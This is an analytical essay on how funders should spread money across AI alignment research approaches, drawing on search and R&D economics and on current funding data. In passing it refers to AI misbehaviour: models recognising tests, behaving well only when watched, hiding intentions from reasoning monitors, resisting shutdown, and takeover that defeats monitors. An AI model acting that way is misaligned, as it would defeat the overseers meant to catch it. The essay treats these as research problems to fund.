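A funder that can wait for results doesn't have to pay for every approach at once. The economist Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best order in which to try them. In his model, each project is a closed box, and the searcher pays a cost, *c*, to open it and discover a reward, *x*. The searcher can open as many boxes as they like but keeps only the best reward. Each box has a *reservation price*, *z*, which solves the equation

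*c* = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)],

where E means the average over all possible rewards. The right side is the average improvement from opening the box if the searcher already has a reward worth *z*. The reservation price is therefore the reward at which opening the box is only just worth the cost. Weitzman proved that the searcher should always open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop once the best reward so far is higher than the reservation price of every closed box.

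If a project has a probability *p* of producing a reward *R* and otherwise produces nothing, the equation simplifies to *z* = *R* − *c*/*p*. Suppose a long shot has a 5% chance of producing 100, a safer project has an even chance of producing 40, and each costs 1. Their reservation prices are

long shot: *z* = 100 − 1 ÷ 0.05 = 80

safer project: *z* = 40 − 1 ÷ 0.5 = 38.

The funder should try the long shot first, even though its average gain after costs is only 4, compared with 19 for the safer project. If the funder began with the safer project, it would still try the long shot even if that project succeeded, so it would always pay for both. If it begins with the long shot, it has a 5% chance of not needing the safer project. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, gives the same explanation for a similar example.

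The order makes little difference here. Starting with the long shot gives an average result of 22.05, compared with 22 for starting with the safer project. The two orders are also close in Weitzman's own example. One technology costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The other costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240. With interest at 10% per period, starting with the riskier one is worth 56.3 and starting with the safer one 55.9. If the firm could develop only one, the safer technology would be far better, worth 55.5 against 19.7. So Weitzman's rule supports testing a cheap long shot early when there will be money left for the safer option, but not choosing the long shot instead.

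Under the rule, if every approach would solve the same problem equally well, the funder should start with the one that has the highest probability of success per dollar. A long shot should go first only if its success would be worth more, for example because the method would still work on much more capable systems.

Weitzman lists the conditions behind this simple rule, and alignment research violates most of them. The searcher must know the costs and probabilities, which must be independent across projects. The projects must run one at a time, and the searcher can't abandon one halfway. The searcher must also care only about the average outcome, be able to return to any earlier result, and have no binding deadline. No project can produce benefits until the search is over. Weitzman notes that if a project can produce benefits earlier, it may be best to start with something cheap and safe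 that helps modestly during the search. A method that makes current models somewhat safer while researchers look for a lasting solution would fit that description.

Economists have relaxed some of these conditions. Weitzman expected the best strategy to become complicated when one box reveals something about the others, though he thought it plausible that a box closely related to many others should be opened earlier. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that reservation prices still give the best order for many kinds of learning. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, allowed the searcher to take a box without looking inside, much as a company might adopt a safety method without testing it. Both the order and the stopping point can then differ from Weitzman's.

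### Deadlines and parallel work

Assuming no deadline is especially unrealistic for a funder that expects very powerful AI within a few years. Suppose each of the ten approaches takes a year to test and only three years remain. If the funder tests one approach at a time, it can try three, for a 14% chance of success. If it tests all ten at once, the chance is 40%. Even without a deadline, testing them one at a time wouldn't save much money, because most of the approaches fail and a funder that stopped at the first success would still pay for eight of the ten on average.

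The economist Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, studied this choice for the US Air Force. He found the case for parallel projects clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, when it was very uncertain which design was best, and when prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells and extends an example about fighter aircraft that Nelson published in 1961. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which the developer can finish for another $50 million in another 20 months. Otherwise, finishing the aircraft costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. The developer can build several prototypes at once and continue with a good one if there is one. The last column adds $1 million for each month the whole project takes.

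| Strategy | Average cost | Average time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0M | 58.0 months | $148.0M |
| Two at once | $88.0M | 50.8 months | $138.8M |
| Three at once | $90.8M | 46.5 months | $137.3M |
| Five at once | $103.9M | 42.3 months | $146.2M |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4M | 65.7 months | $146.1M |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, and three are best once the cost of delay is included. The last row is Scherer's addition. Building prototypes one after another is the cheapest strategy but the slowest, and it is the best of the five only if a month of delay costs less than about $0.5 million.

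The two strategies also work well together. Scherer calculated the cheapest schedule for a developer who wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods, when each project has a 5% chance of succeeding. The schedule was to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 projects in successive periods, stopping as soon as one succeeded. In a related calculation, splitting the projects into two rounds was substantially more profitable than running them all at once, while a third or fourth round added little. Staging helps more when researchers can learn from earlier failures. A funder with a few years left might therefore plan two rounds of grants, with a broad first round.

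The Manhattan Project shows how many approaches a government may fund when delay would be very harmful. According to Scherer, the United States initially supported five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so a programme that had backed only the early favourite could easily have chosen badly.

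Dasgupta and Maskin's model also applies to deadlines, because the quality of a result can represent how soon it arrives, making the better of two projects the one that finishes first. Suppose a project is equally likely to take two years or six, and the deadline is in three years. One project has a 50% chance of finishing in time, and two independent projects have a 75% chance that at least one will. If both projects rely on the same assumption, and it determines how long they take, the chance stays at 50%. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that parallel research need not be wasteful, unless the greater productivity of one large project over two small ones outweighs the benefit of diversifying.

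A deadline is a reason to run more projects at once, but not necessarily riskier ones. Weitzman expected a binding time limit to shift the best strategy towards less risky projects. An ambitious theoretical programme that needs 15 years may be an excellent investment for a patient funder but nearly worthless to one that expects to need the answer in five.

### Whether one success is enough

The calculations so far assume that only the best result counts. If results add up, or if safety requires several things to work at the same time, the funder should judge its portfolio differently. The table compares these cases for two projects that each have an even chance of success.

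| What the funder needs | Projects are independent | Projects succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 75% | 50% |
| As many successes as possible | 1 on average | 1 on average |
| Both successes | 25% | 50% |

When one success is enough, a funder wants projects that fail for different reasons. When the projects' results add together, correlation between them doesn't change the average total, but it makes very good and very bad outcomes more likely. When two projects must both succeed, correlation raises the chance that they do.

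High-variance research is worth much more when only the best result counts than when results add up. Ten steady projects that each produce 10 units of value have the same average total, 100, as ten independent long shots that each have a 5% chance of producing 200 and otherwise produce nothing. But if only the best result counts, the steady projects are worth 10 and the long shots are worth about 80 on average.

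If every part has to work, the funder should look for the weakest part. Suppose a safe system needs four independent parts, three with a 90% chance of working and one with a 20% chance. The chance that all four work is about 15%. Improving the weak part by 10 percentage points raises this to 22%, while improving one of the strong parts by the same amount raises it only to 16%. Funding three attempts at the weak part could therefore be very useful, but funding three rival versions of a strong part would be a poor use of money.

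The phrase "layers of defence" can describe two cases. In the first, several monitors watch a model and any one of them can stop a dangerous action, so one success is enough. In the second, safety depends on a well-behaved model, secure servers and honest test results, and a failure in any of them could be disastrous. A funder has to decide which case applies before using the formula for ten approaches.

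### Whether researchers spread out on their own

A funder has less need to diversify if researchers already do so. In Kitcher's model, researchers who each choose the better method all end up on the same one, even when the community would do better if they split between methods. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because a few people, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when there seemed to be a physical proof that continents couldn't move.

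Ambition can raise the chance of success by drawing some researchers away from the better method. Suppose there is a prize for the discovery, and everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. As the better method gets crowded, some researchers will switch to the other one, where they would have fewer competitors. In the earlier example with 400 researchers, about 340 would end up on the better method and 60 on the other. The chance of a discovery would be 47%, compared with 40% if everyone used the better method and 49% with the best division.

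This works less well if a method needs a critical mass of researchers. A single researcher who leaves the popular method can't make the neglected one viable, so nobody moves. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this problem because they can move a whole group at once. A funder can do the same by paying for a complete team instead of a few scattered researchers.

Dasgupta and Maskin find that competing firms choose projects that are too similar. Suppose two laboratories can use method A, which has a 30% chance of working, or method B, which independently has a 16% chance. If both choose A, they succeed or fail together, and each has a 15% chance of winning the race. If one switches to B, the chance that somebody succeeds rises from 30% to 41%, but the laboratory that switched has only a 13.6% chance of winning. It therefore has no reason to switch, though society would benefit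 if it did.

Prize-seekers in the 400-person example make the same mistake by putting 60 researchers on the second method when 165 would be best. But Dasgupta and Maskin also find that competition can push firms into projects that are too risky. So a funder that wants to correct for competition should look for projects that differ from what companies already do, some of which may be fairly safe.

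### Simulated scientific communities

Kitcher assumes that researchers know roughly how likely each method is to succeed. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) instead simulated scientists who know only what they or others have already explored. The scientists move around a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square represents a way of doing research, and its height represents the importance of what a scientist would discover there. Most of the grid is flat, but there are two hills.

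Some of the scientists ignore each other and move uphill whenever they can. Ten of these scientists found both peaks in 95 of 100 simulations, though sometimes very slowly. *Followers*, who prefer squares that others have visited, did much worse. Groups of ten never found both peaks, and groups of 200 did so only 12% of the time. *Mavericks*, who avoid squares that others have visited, did far better than either of the other types. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive.

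This model does not show that a funder should look only for mavericks, because it leaves out the main reason to concentrate funding on a few approaches. Research in the model costs nothing and takes the same time everywhere, so a maverick never uses up a budget on a bad idea, and no project needs a critical mass.

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, argues that Weisberg and Muldoon's model favours a community made up entirely of mavericks only because of implausible modelling choices. Her own version shows a benefit from combining scientists who explore with scientists who follow, but only under certain conditions. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, argue that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that errors in Weisberg and Muldoon's work undermine its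 case for dividing labour at all. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the original results in another programming language but found that small changes to the simulated scientists' rules could make an important difference. These simulations are not a sound basis for deciding what fraction of a funder's grants should go to unconventional researchers.

In a 2010 model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, the problem is instead that a community may agree too soon. Doctors choose between two treatments and learn about a treatment only when somebody uses it. Suppose the new treatment helps 55% of patients and the old one helps 50%. In a first trial with ten patients, the new treatment has a 26% chance of helping fewer than five. If every doctor hears about such a result and returns to the old treatment, nobody will collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

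Zollman found that a community of doctors was more likely to reach the right answer if its members shared their results less widely, or if some began with views strong enough to survive a few bad results. Doing both could keep the community divided for too long. In alignment research, this supports paying someone to continue with an unpopular approach for a limited time after an early failure, particularly if the first test was small.

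### Conditions that favour each strategy

| | Favours many approaches | Favours few approaches |
|---|---|---|
| What the funder needs | One success is enough | Results add up, and the best approach can still use more money |
| Reasons for failure | Different for each approach | One doubtful assumption behind most of them |
| Minimum useful grant | Small compared with the budget | Most of the budget |
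| Difference in promise | Small or hard to judge | Large and well supported |
| Available researchers | Enough to staff several approaches | Barely enough for one |
| Time | Too little to test approaches one after another | Enough to wait for each result |

If every part of a system has to work, neither column applies as it stands. The funder has to pay for every part and may want to pay for several attempts at the weakest one.

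Moderate problems can also reverse the choice when they occur together. In the earlier example, the funder chooses between ten approaches with a 5% chance of success each and a strong one with a 20% chance. If splitting the budget cuts each of the ten to 3%, the chance that at least one works is still 26%. If they keep their 5% but share an assumption that has a 30% chance of holding, that chance is 25%. In either case, the funder should back the ten. But if both problems occur, the chance falls to 19.5%, and the strong approach becomes slightly better. When the options are this close, the funder would probably do more good by replacing two or three of the ten with approaches that don't need the shared assumption than by refining its estimates of the probabilities.

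## How alignment funding is spread now, and the dispute over it

The most complete overview of alignment research, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, counts people and papers rather than money. It sorts research from the year to November 2025 into about 70 agendas and estimates the number of full-time staff on most of them. Coefficient Giving funded the review.

### Where the people are

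The table adds up Arb's staff estimates and the papers and posts it lists. Five agendas have no staff estimate, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides for a human judge.

| Kind of work | Full-time staff | Papers and posts |
|---|---|---|
| Training models towards preferred outputs | Over 500 | 43 |
| Interpretability | 380–930 | 202 |
| Evaluations and attacks on models | At least 360 | 183 |
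| Control, safeguards and monitoring | At least 115 | 45 |
| Better training data | 85–280 | 24 |
| Other work on model behaviour | 65–285 | 46 |
| Models' values and personalities | 45–100 | 64 |
| Many AI systems and many people | 40–65 | 62 |
| AI systems that help supervise or explain AI | 20–80 | 25 |
| Theory | 15–75 | 65 |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 10–115 | 13 |

The totals are too high because one person can appear under several agendas. Even without the first row, the low estimates add up to more than 1,100 people, nearly twice the 620 in the September 2025 headcount. But the broad ranking is probably right, since correcting for any plausible amount of double counting would still leave theory smaller than interpretability.

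Counting publications would give a different ranking. The companies' training teams are probably the largest group, but they account for only about 6% of the items listed. Theory accounts for more items, with perhaps a tenth of the staff.

The review also has known weaknesses. Arb's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and aren't specialists in most of the topics. Someone from the software company AE Studio pointed out that the company's entry originally gave invented titles for three real pieces of work and cited a critique that didn't exist. The entry now gives the correct titles. Shallow Review's *Methodology* acknowledges that the project mostly captures work already clear enough to write a paper about, so it probably undercounts the early, unconventional ideas that matter most in this dispute.

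### Who pays for what

Companies pay for most of the training work and much of the work on safeguards and monitoring, but their dedicated safety teams are small. Arb estimates that these teams make up under 5% of staff at one of the five companies it compares and under 1% at another.

Philanthropic money reaches a wider range of topics. Arb names Coefficient Giving as a funder of at least 26 agendas, from tests for bioweapons knowledge to mathematical theories of agents. In early 2025 the foundation offered $40 million for research in 21 technical areas. Most of these involve experiments on existing models, such as attacking them, testing for sophisticated misbehaviour or examining their internal workings, but theory and ambitious new approaches were also eligible. An equal split would have given each area $1.9 million, enough to employ about six researchers for a year at $300,000 each.

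Spending on alignment in the narrow sense may be much smaller than these lists suggest. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that the foundation, which funds Transformer, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The foundation's technical safety team gave $46 million that year, so by this estimate about a quarter went to alignment and oversight.

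The 2026 grants will change how alignment funding is spread. *AI control* is the study of how to get useful work from a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Arb estimates that the field had between 5 and 50 full-time staff in 2025. Redwood Research, one of its main centres, is due to receive more than $35 million a year, enough to pay for over 110 people at $300,000 each. Redwood will probably spend some of that on compute and other topics, but control could still become one of the better-funded directions.

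### Approaches that could fail together

The field is less diverse than a count of 70 agendas suggests. The training work in the table's first row includes at least six agendas, such as adjusting a model after its main training and giving it better instructions when it runs. According to Arb Research, all of them assume, among other things, that progress will be smooth, that models won't develop hidden goals of their own, that deceiving people successfully at the first attempt is hard, and that dangerous abilities are harder to achieve than alignment. If capable models learn to behave well only when someone is checking, all six could fail at once.

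Evaluations rely on a related assumption, that models behave in tests roughly as they do in use. One of the critiques Arb cites is *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. If a model can recognise a test, another 20 tests of the same kind may reveal little. Interpretability can help because a researcher who can read a model's internal state doesn't have to trust its answers. However, the parts researchers can read may not be the parts that matter.

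Arb also guesses which problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded, using a list of 13 problems by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad. Shallow Review's *Orthodox Problems* gives the number of agendas for each. These are some of them:

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
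| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A system has reasons to resist being shut down or changed | 6 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe system first | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous abilities | 1 |
| The plans needed may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

An agenda can address several problems, and the top three problems account for 62% of the matches between agendas and problems. That alone doesn't justify moving money to the problems at the bottom of the table. Dealing with an unsafe rival is partly a job for governments, and the review leaves out policy work. Perhaps nobody has a promising idea for handling plans too complex to check. The gap in work on resistance to shutdown looks more like neglect, since researchers can study the problem directly and some of the agendas that address it are very small. Arb estimates that two agendas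 on keeping AI systems correctable have 1 to 10 people each.

Funders can introduce correlation too. If Coefficient Giving's staff misjudge what makes a project promising, the mistake could affect a third of the agendas on Arb's list. International agreement on priorities wouldn't necessarily correct it. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers risk assessment and building reliable systems, from specification to verification. Experts can agree that these areas all matter and still disagree about which methods will work.

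### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the clearest recent attempt to fund a broad range of approaches. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the institute says it deliberately chose areas it thinks the safety community "currently underrates". According to its *Our priority research areas*, the programme aims to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and to design systems that don't try.

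UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The 60 winners come from eight countries, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Their fields range from cryptography to economics. The government's grants page, *The Alignment Project*, says grants are typically between £50,000 and £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, they would average £450,000 each, enough to pay roughly two researchers for a year.

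The institute describes three projects that differ a great deal:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a "Scientist AI" that judges claims instead of pursuing goals. One component proposes hypotheses in ordinary language, and another, trained to act as little as possible on its own, checks them.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, with colleagues, are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. They will study how a system adapts to its users over time, and what changes when its designers can decide what it remembers or forgets.
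- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers could predict which kind of model they will get, and perhaps steer training away from misaligned ones.

These projects would mostly fail for different reasons. A checker might miss a clever falsehood without making training any less predictable, and a training method that proved too slow wouldn't affect the economics. Funding three projects like these therefore diversifies more than funding three new tests for deception.

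Not all of them are short of other backers, though. Arb lists six other funders of Scientist AI, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Gates Foundation. Funders also find it difficult to be equally well informed about every approach. UK AISI acknowledges that its agenda goes into most detail on debate and on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, partly because its own teams have worked on those questions.

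The government announced a second round of the programme in February 2026, and the institute expected to reopen applications that summer. But according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Making many small first grants is most useful when the funder can expand the few that go well. If no similar round follows, grantees with promising results will have to persuade other funders to support them.

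A single grant can also be larger than the whole programme. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, compared with the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million). Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was the institute's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began. Resolution may pursue several approaches, but the same leaders will choose them all.

Several narrow funders with different priorities could together cover more areas than a single large funder that tries to cover everything. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, for example, accepts proposals only in four areas that the institute considers underexplored: security technology, automated research and forecasting, safe interactions among many AI systems, and neurotechnology.

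### The case for breadth

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made an early case for pursuing many approaches in a 2017 post, *Portfolio approach to AI safety research*. Nobody knew how advanced AI systems would work, so she wanted different teams to start from different assumptions. One such assumption is that future systems will resemble current ones closely enough for today's solutions to work on them. Some of the research would turn out to be useless, but a mix made it more likely that at least some teams would be right.

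The best reply to Krakovna's argument is that giving every assumption from 2017 equal weight would ignore what the field has learned since. Large language models now dominate AI development, so research on them no longer rests on a guess about which technology will matter in the next few years. But the argument doesn't require equal weight, and some important assumptions are still uncertain. For example, researchers know much less about whether powerful systems will hide their intentions than about what those systems look like.

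AE Studio looks for good ideas that other people have overlooked. Its staff work with theorists who need engineers, build quick prototypes, and prefer methods with a "negative alignment tax", which improve a model's abilities as well as its alignment. In one project, they try to reduce deception by making a model represent itself and others more similarly. Arb estimates that about 15 people work on this programme, which the company funds with its own money.

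The obvious objection is that ideas are often neglected because experts have examined them and found them weak. Whether that settles the matter depends on how crowded the popular approaches are. Suppose a popular approach could reach a 40% chance of success with unlimited staff and a neglected one only 2%. Using the first of Kitcher's return functions, with *k* at 0.01 and five people already on the neglected approach, one more researcher is worth the following:

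| People on the popular approach | Better place for the next researcher |
|---|---|
| 100 | Popular approach, by a factor of about ten |
| 500 | Neglected approach, by a factor of about four |

So a funder can be right to pay for an idea even if an expert is right that it is 20 times less promising. AE Studio's argument is much stronger for fields where adding people no longer produces new results, but funders rarely know how close a popular approach is to that point.

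Even without a law or pledge, companies would have a reason to adopt a method that also improves capability. That is an advantage if less careful developers are part of the danger. But such methods also have the spillover problem discussed earlier.

OpenAI made a different case in February 2026, when it contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project. It argued for outside research that would matter if today's methods don't scale to much more capable systems. Suppose today's methods have a 60% chance of scaling. A grant for alternatives that creates a 5% chance of success in the other 40% of cases would add two percentage points to the overall chance of success. The same money spent on today's methods would do more good only if it raised their chance of scaling by more than two points. A small grant probably couldn't do that, because companies already have hundreds of people working on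 those methods.

The strongest reply is that the alternatives might fail in the same circumstances as today's methods. If today's methods stop working because capabilities jump suddenly, a small theory group may have no time to turn its results into something a company can use. A funder should therefore ask how an alternative could be applied to a frontier model at short notice. OpenAI's contribution was also small, worth about $7.5 million, or less than two hours of the company's planned compute spending for 2026. This suggests that OpenAI values the insurance less than the argument might imply, or expects others to pay for most of it, though the argument could still be right.

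### The case for concentration

A common objection to deliberate diversification is that researchers should work on what they think is most likely to succeed. People usually do better work on ideas they believe in, and they know things about their field that outside planners don't. Asking someone to spend five years on an approach they expect to fail, so that the field covers it, wastes that knowledge. Disagreement can also produce diversity without anyone planning it. Arb quotes the researcher Abram Demski, who saw collaborators move into separate lines of research over a decade because their tastes differed.

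However, researchers don't form their opinions independently. They learn from the same mentors, apply to the same funders and notice which topics lead to jobs at AI companies. Demski also describes his own circle recently converging again, which could mean that they have found something important or that they have influenced one another. The objection is right about individual researchers, but funders can still diversify by supporting people who sincerely disagree, without asking anyone to work against their own judgement.

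Another argument for concentrating funding is that some research is useful only when it is nearly complete. *Reverse engineering* means working out the algorithms inside a model in enough detail to predict what it will do in new situations. If researchers understand 80% of a model, a dangerous goal could be in the other 20%. A mathematical guarantee that covers only most of a system has the same weakness. Splitting money among several such programmes could waste all of it by leaving each with too little to get close to completion.

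It is hard to know which programme will mature. One example is sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that correspond to recognisable concepts. Arb counts 50 to 100 people working on them and 44 papers and posts, more papers and posts than for any other interpretability agenda. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and made the technique a lower priority. The episode shows that a popular technique with plenty of people can disappoint. It doesn't prove that concentration was a mistake, because other researchers still think the technique is promising and another few years might vindicate them. But unless a funder has decided in advance what progress should look like, it is hard to tell whether a technique needs more time or doesn't work.

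The argument from maturity also doesn't favour consensus directions over others. A strange mathematical programme that needs 50 people for eight years deserves concentrated funding as much as a popular one does, and perhaps more, because companies are unlikely to finish it themselves.

The third reason to concentrate funding is lack of time. According to Arb, leaders of four large AI companies have given dates between mid-2027 and 2035 for AI that fully automates AI research or, in one case, for superintelligence. If they are right, a method that works on current models could be more useful than a deeper one that arrives too late. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, similarly favours simple tools for specific safety problems over a complete account of how a model works. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research has argued for trying to automate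 safety research as soon as possible.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely the field is to have more time. Suppose a theoretical programme needs ten years and would then have a 30% chance of success, while a method for current models would be ready in two years and has a 6% chance. If the field has a 10% chance of getting ten years, the theoretical programme's overall chance of success is 3%, half that of the quicker method. Raising the chance of getting ten years to 40% raises the programme's overall chance to 12%, twice that of the quicker method.

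Supporters of theory have two good replies. The first is that AI systems may soon speed up research, so a programme that would take people ten years could take much less, provided some people still understand it well enough to direct the work and spot mistakes. This reply is weaker for theoretical questions without a clear test of success, because agents have so far done badly on open-ended research. The second is that companies already have strong reasons to fund whatever helps current models, so philanthropists can add more by funding other work.

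A deadline also favours running several quick approaches in parallel, as the earlier calculations showed. Researchers can already try control, tests for deception, better training data and monitoring of written reasoning on existing models.

### Disagreement about probabilities and about payoffs

Two funders can agree on every project's chance of success and still choose different portfolios, because they disagree about what success is worth. Suppose one grant would fund better monitoring that is certain to remove 10% of the remaining risk, and another would fund a long shot that might remove all of it. The table shows the average risk reduction from each, depending on the long shot's chance of success and on whether partial improvements help.

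| | Partial improvements help | Only a full solution helps |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot has a 5% chance | Monitoring 10%, long shot 5% | Monitoring 0%, long shot 5% |
| Long shot has a 15% chance | Monitoring 10%, long shot 15% | Monitoring 0%, long shot 15% |

The table's rows differ in a probability, and its columns differ in how payoffs work. A supporter of monitoring who would switch after seeing better evidence for the long shot disagrees about probabilities. Someone who thinks monitoring is useless against a superintelligent system would fund the long shot even at a 5% chance of success, and more evidence about its chances would hardly affect that decision.

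Most of the arguments above are about probabilities. Krakovna is uncertain which assumptions are true, OpenAI is uncertain whether current methods will scale, and the argument from short timelines depends on when powerful AI arrives. Experiments can settle some of these questions. The automated researchers' methods carried over to somewhat larger models, which is encouraging but far from a test on systems more capable than their supervisors. Funding tests of how well methods work as models improve could help both sides, because the results would show how much insurance the field needs.

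The arguments from maturity and neglect are about how results depend on the amount invested in one approach, and past grants can provide some evidence of this. A field that doubled its staff and solved no more of its own stated problems is probably close to saturation. If several teams stopped just short of a usable result, they may have needed larger grants.

How partial successes combine is harder to test, because it depends on what kind of failure would cause a catastrophe. If the main danger is a long series of mistakes by moderately capable systems, every improvement helps, but if it is one undetected takeover by a system that can defeat every monitor, small improvements may only delay it. Funders should state openly which danger they consider the main one. Otherwise they may argue about a theory project's chances when they actually disagree about whether monitoring can be enough.

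Approaches can also interfere with one another, which both sides usually overlook in their arguments. Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only while that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Training a model until its reasoning looks harmless may teach it to hide its intentions, which would make monitoring useless. One reader of Arb's review raised a similar concern that control might prevent the small incidents that would otherwise warn people of a larger problem. When two approaches conflict like this, funding both doesn't diversify the portfolio unless someone also makes companies keep the monitored reasoning out of training.

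## Choosing, staging and stopping projects

A funder that wants a broad portfolio can still end up with a narrow one, because some ways of choosing grants reject unusual projects one at a time. After the first grants, the funder also has to decide which projects to keep funding, since a few deserve much more money and most should probably end.

### Averaging a panel's scores

Many public research councils rely on panels. Each reviewer scores every proposal, and the council ranks the proposals by average score and funds them from the top until the money runs out. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 10, and the funder has money for only one of the proposals.

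| | Steady proposal | Unusual proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 7 | 10 |
| Reviewer B | 7 | 4 |
| Reviewer C | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 6 |

The steady proposal wins, although no one is excited about it and Reviewer A gave the other proposal the highest possible score. If only Reviewer A understands the other proposal's unusual method, the panel has outvoted the member best able to judge it.

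The scale causes part of the problem. A 10 can mean "slightly better than a 9" or "worth fifty times as much", and both count the same in the average. If the reviewers had estimated value instead, A might have given the unusual proposal a 40 while B and C still gave it a 4. Its average would then be 16, and it would win. Asking reviewers to estimate value therefore fixes some of the problem while keeping averaging, but it also rewards reviewers who exaggerate.

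Averaging reviewers' scores protects against individual mistakes. Suppose each reviewer has a 5% chance of loving any given worthless proposal. If one enthusiast is enough to get a grant, a panel of three independent reviewers would fund about 14% of worthless proposals, and a panel of twelve would fund about 46%. Letting single reviewers decide makes more sense if each has a limited budget and has to choose among the proposals they love.

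### Staff who find projects themselves

According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research rather than through applications. In a process like this, a staff member looks for a gap in the field, approaches people who could fill it, examines their plan and budget, and tries to persuade whoever controls the money to fund them. Staff can notice that nobody is working on a particular assumption, which a panel that scores proposals one by one is likely to miss. An unusual project also needs approval from fewer people.

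But those few people affect everything the foundation funds, and they can't investigate someone they have never heard of. Macroscopic Ventures, which also finds most of its grants itself, doesn't respond to most of the proposals it receives. In September 2026 Coefficient opened its process somewhat by launching Project Tailwind, a call for founders to start new AI safety organisations. Anyone can submit an idea, although Coefficient's staff wrote the list of initiatives they want to fund.

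### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to combine many people's judgements without averaging out their differences. In 2025 it used 12 part-time evaluators, called recommenders, in its *S-process* (short for "simulation process"). The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that each recommender estimates how much good every additional dollar would do at each organisation. The estimate is a curve rather than a single score because the first $100,000 might keep a small team going while the fifth $100,000 adds little. The recommenders discuss the applicants and adjust their curves, while the funder draws similar curves for the recommenders to determine how much money to entrust to each.

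An algorithm then distributes money on behalf of each recommender in turn, using that person's curves to set priorities (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The funder can make final adjustments. If the three reviewers in the earlier example each controlled $200,000, Reviewer A's money would go to the unusual proposal and the rest to the steady one, so the unusual proposal would get a third of the money instead of nothing.

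According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the S-Process is intended to favour things that at least one recommender is excited to fund over things that everyone is willing to fund.

The 2025 results allow a rough comparison with averaging, because the fund also created an artificial recommender from the average of everyone's curves. The human recommenders worked in three tracks, with six people in the Main Track and three in each of the others. The table shows how much each track and the artificial recommender gave to three organisations. PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems.

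| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got nearly all of its money from one track and nothing from the average. FAR.AI had modest support in all three tracks and did very well from the average. The zeros may exaggerate the difference, since another dollar is worth less to an organisation that other recommenders have already funded. The champions' money was also largely conditional, as $1.39 million of the institute's $1.6 million was a promise to match other people's donations.

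Taking turns doesn't guarantee that influence stays evenly spread. In 2026 the fund recommended $63 million in its main round, about twice the full-year amount in its plan, which the earlier count of funders used. Manifund reports that the Freedom Track accounted for $31.2 million of this, although the fund had expected it to distribute $2 million to $4 million. If the funders trust one group of recommenders much more than the others, the portfolio can end up neglecting whatever that group overlooks.

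Relying on champions is also riskier when a project could do harm, for example by speeding up capability research. When a panel scores a project, an opponent's low score counts against it. A recommender in the S-process can decline to fund a project but can't stop somebody else from funding it. In 2026 the fund set up a panel of nine outside organisations to give opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. The panel has no veto. The fund's chief executive acknowledged that the round involved confusion and delays, and that some grants the recommenders wanted never went ahead.

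### Independent regrantors

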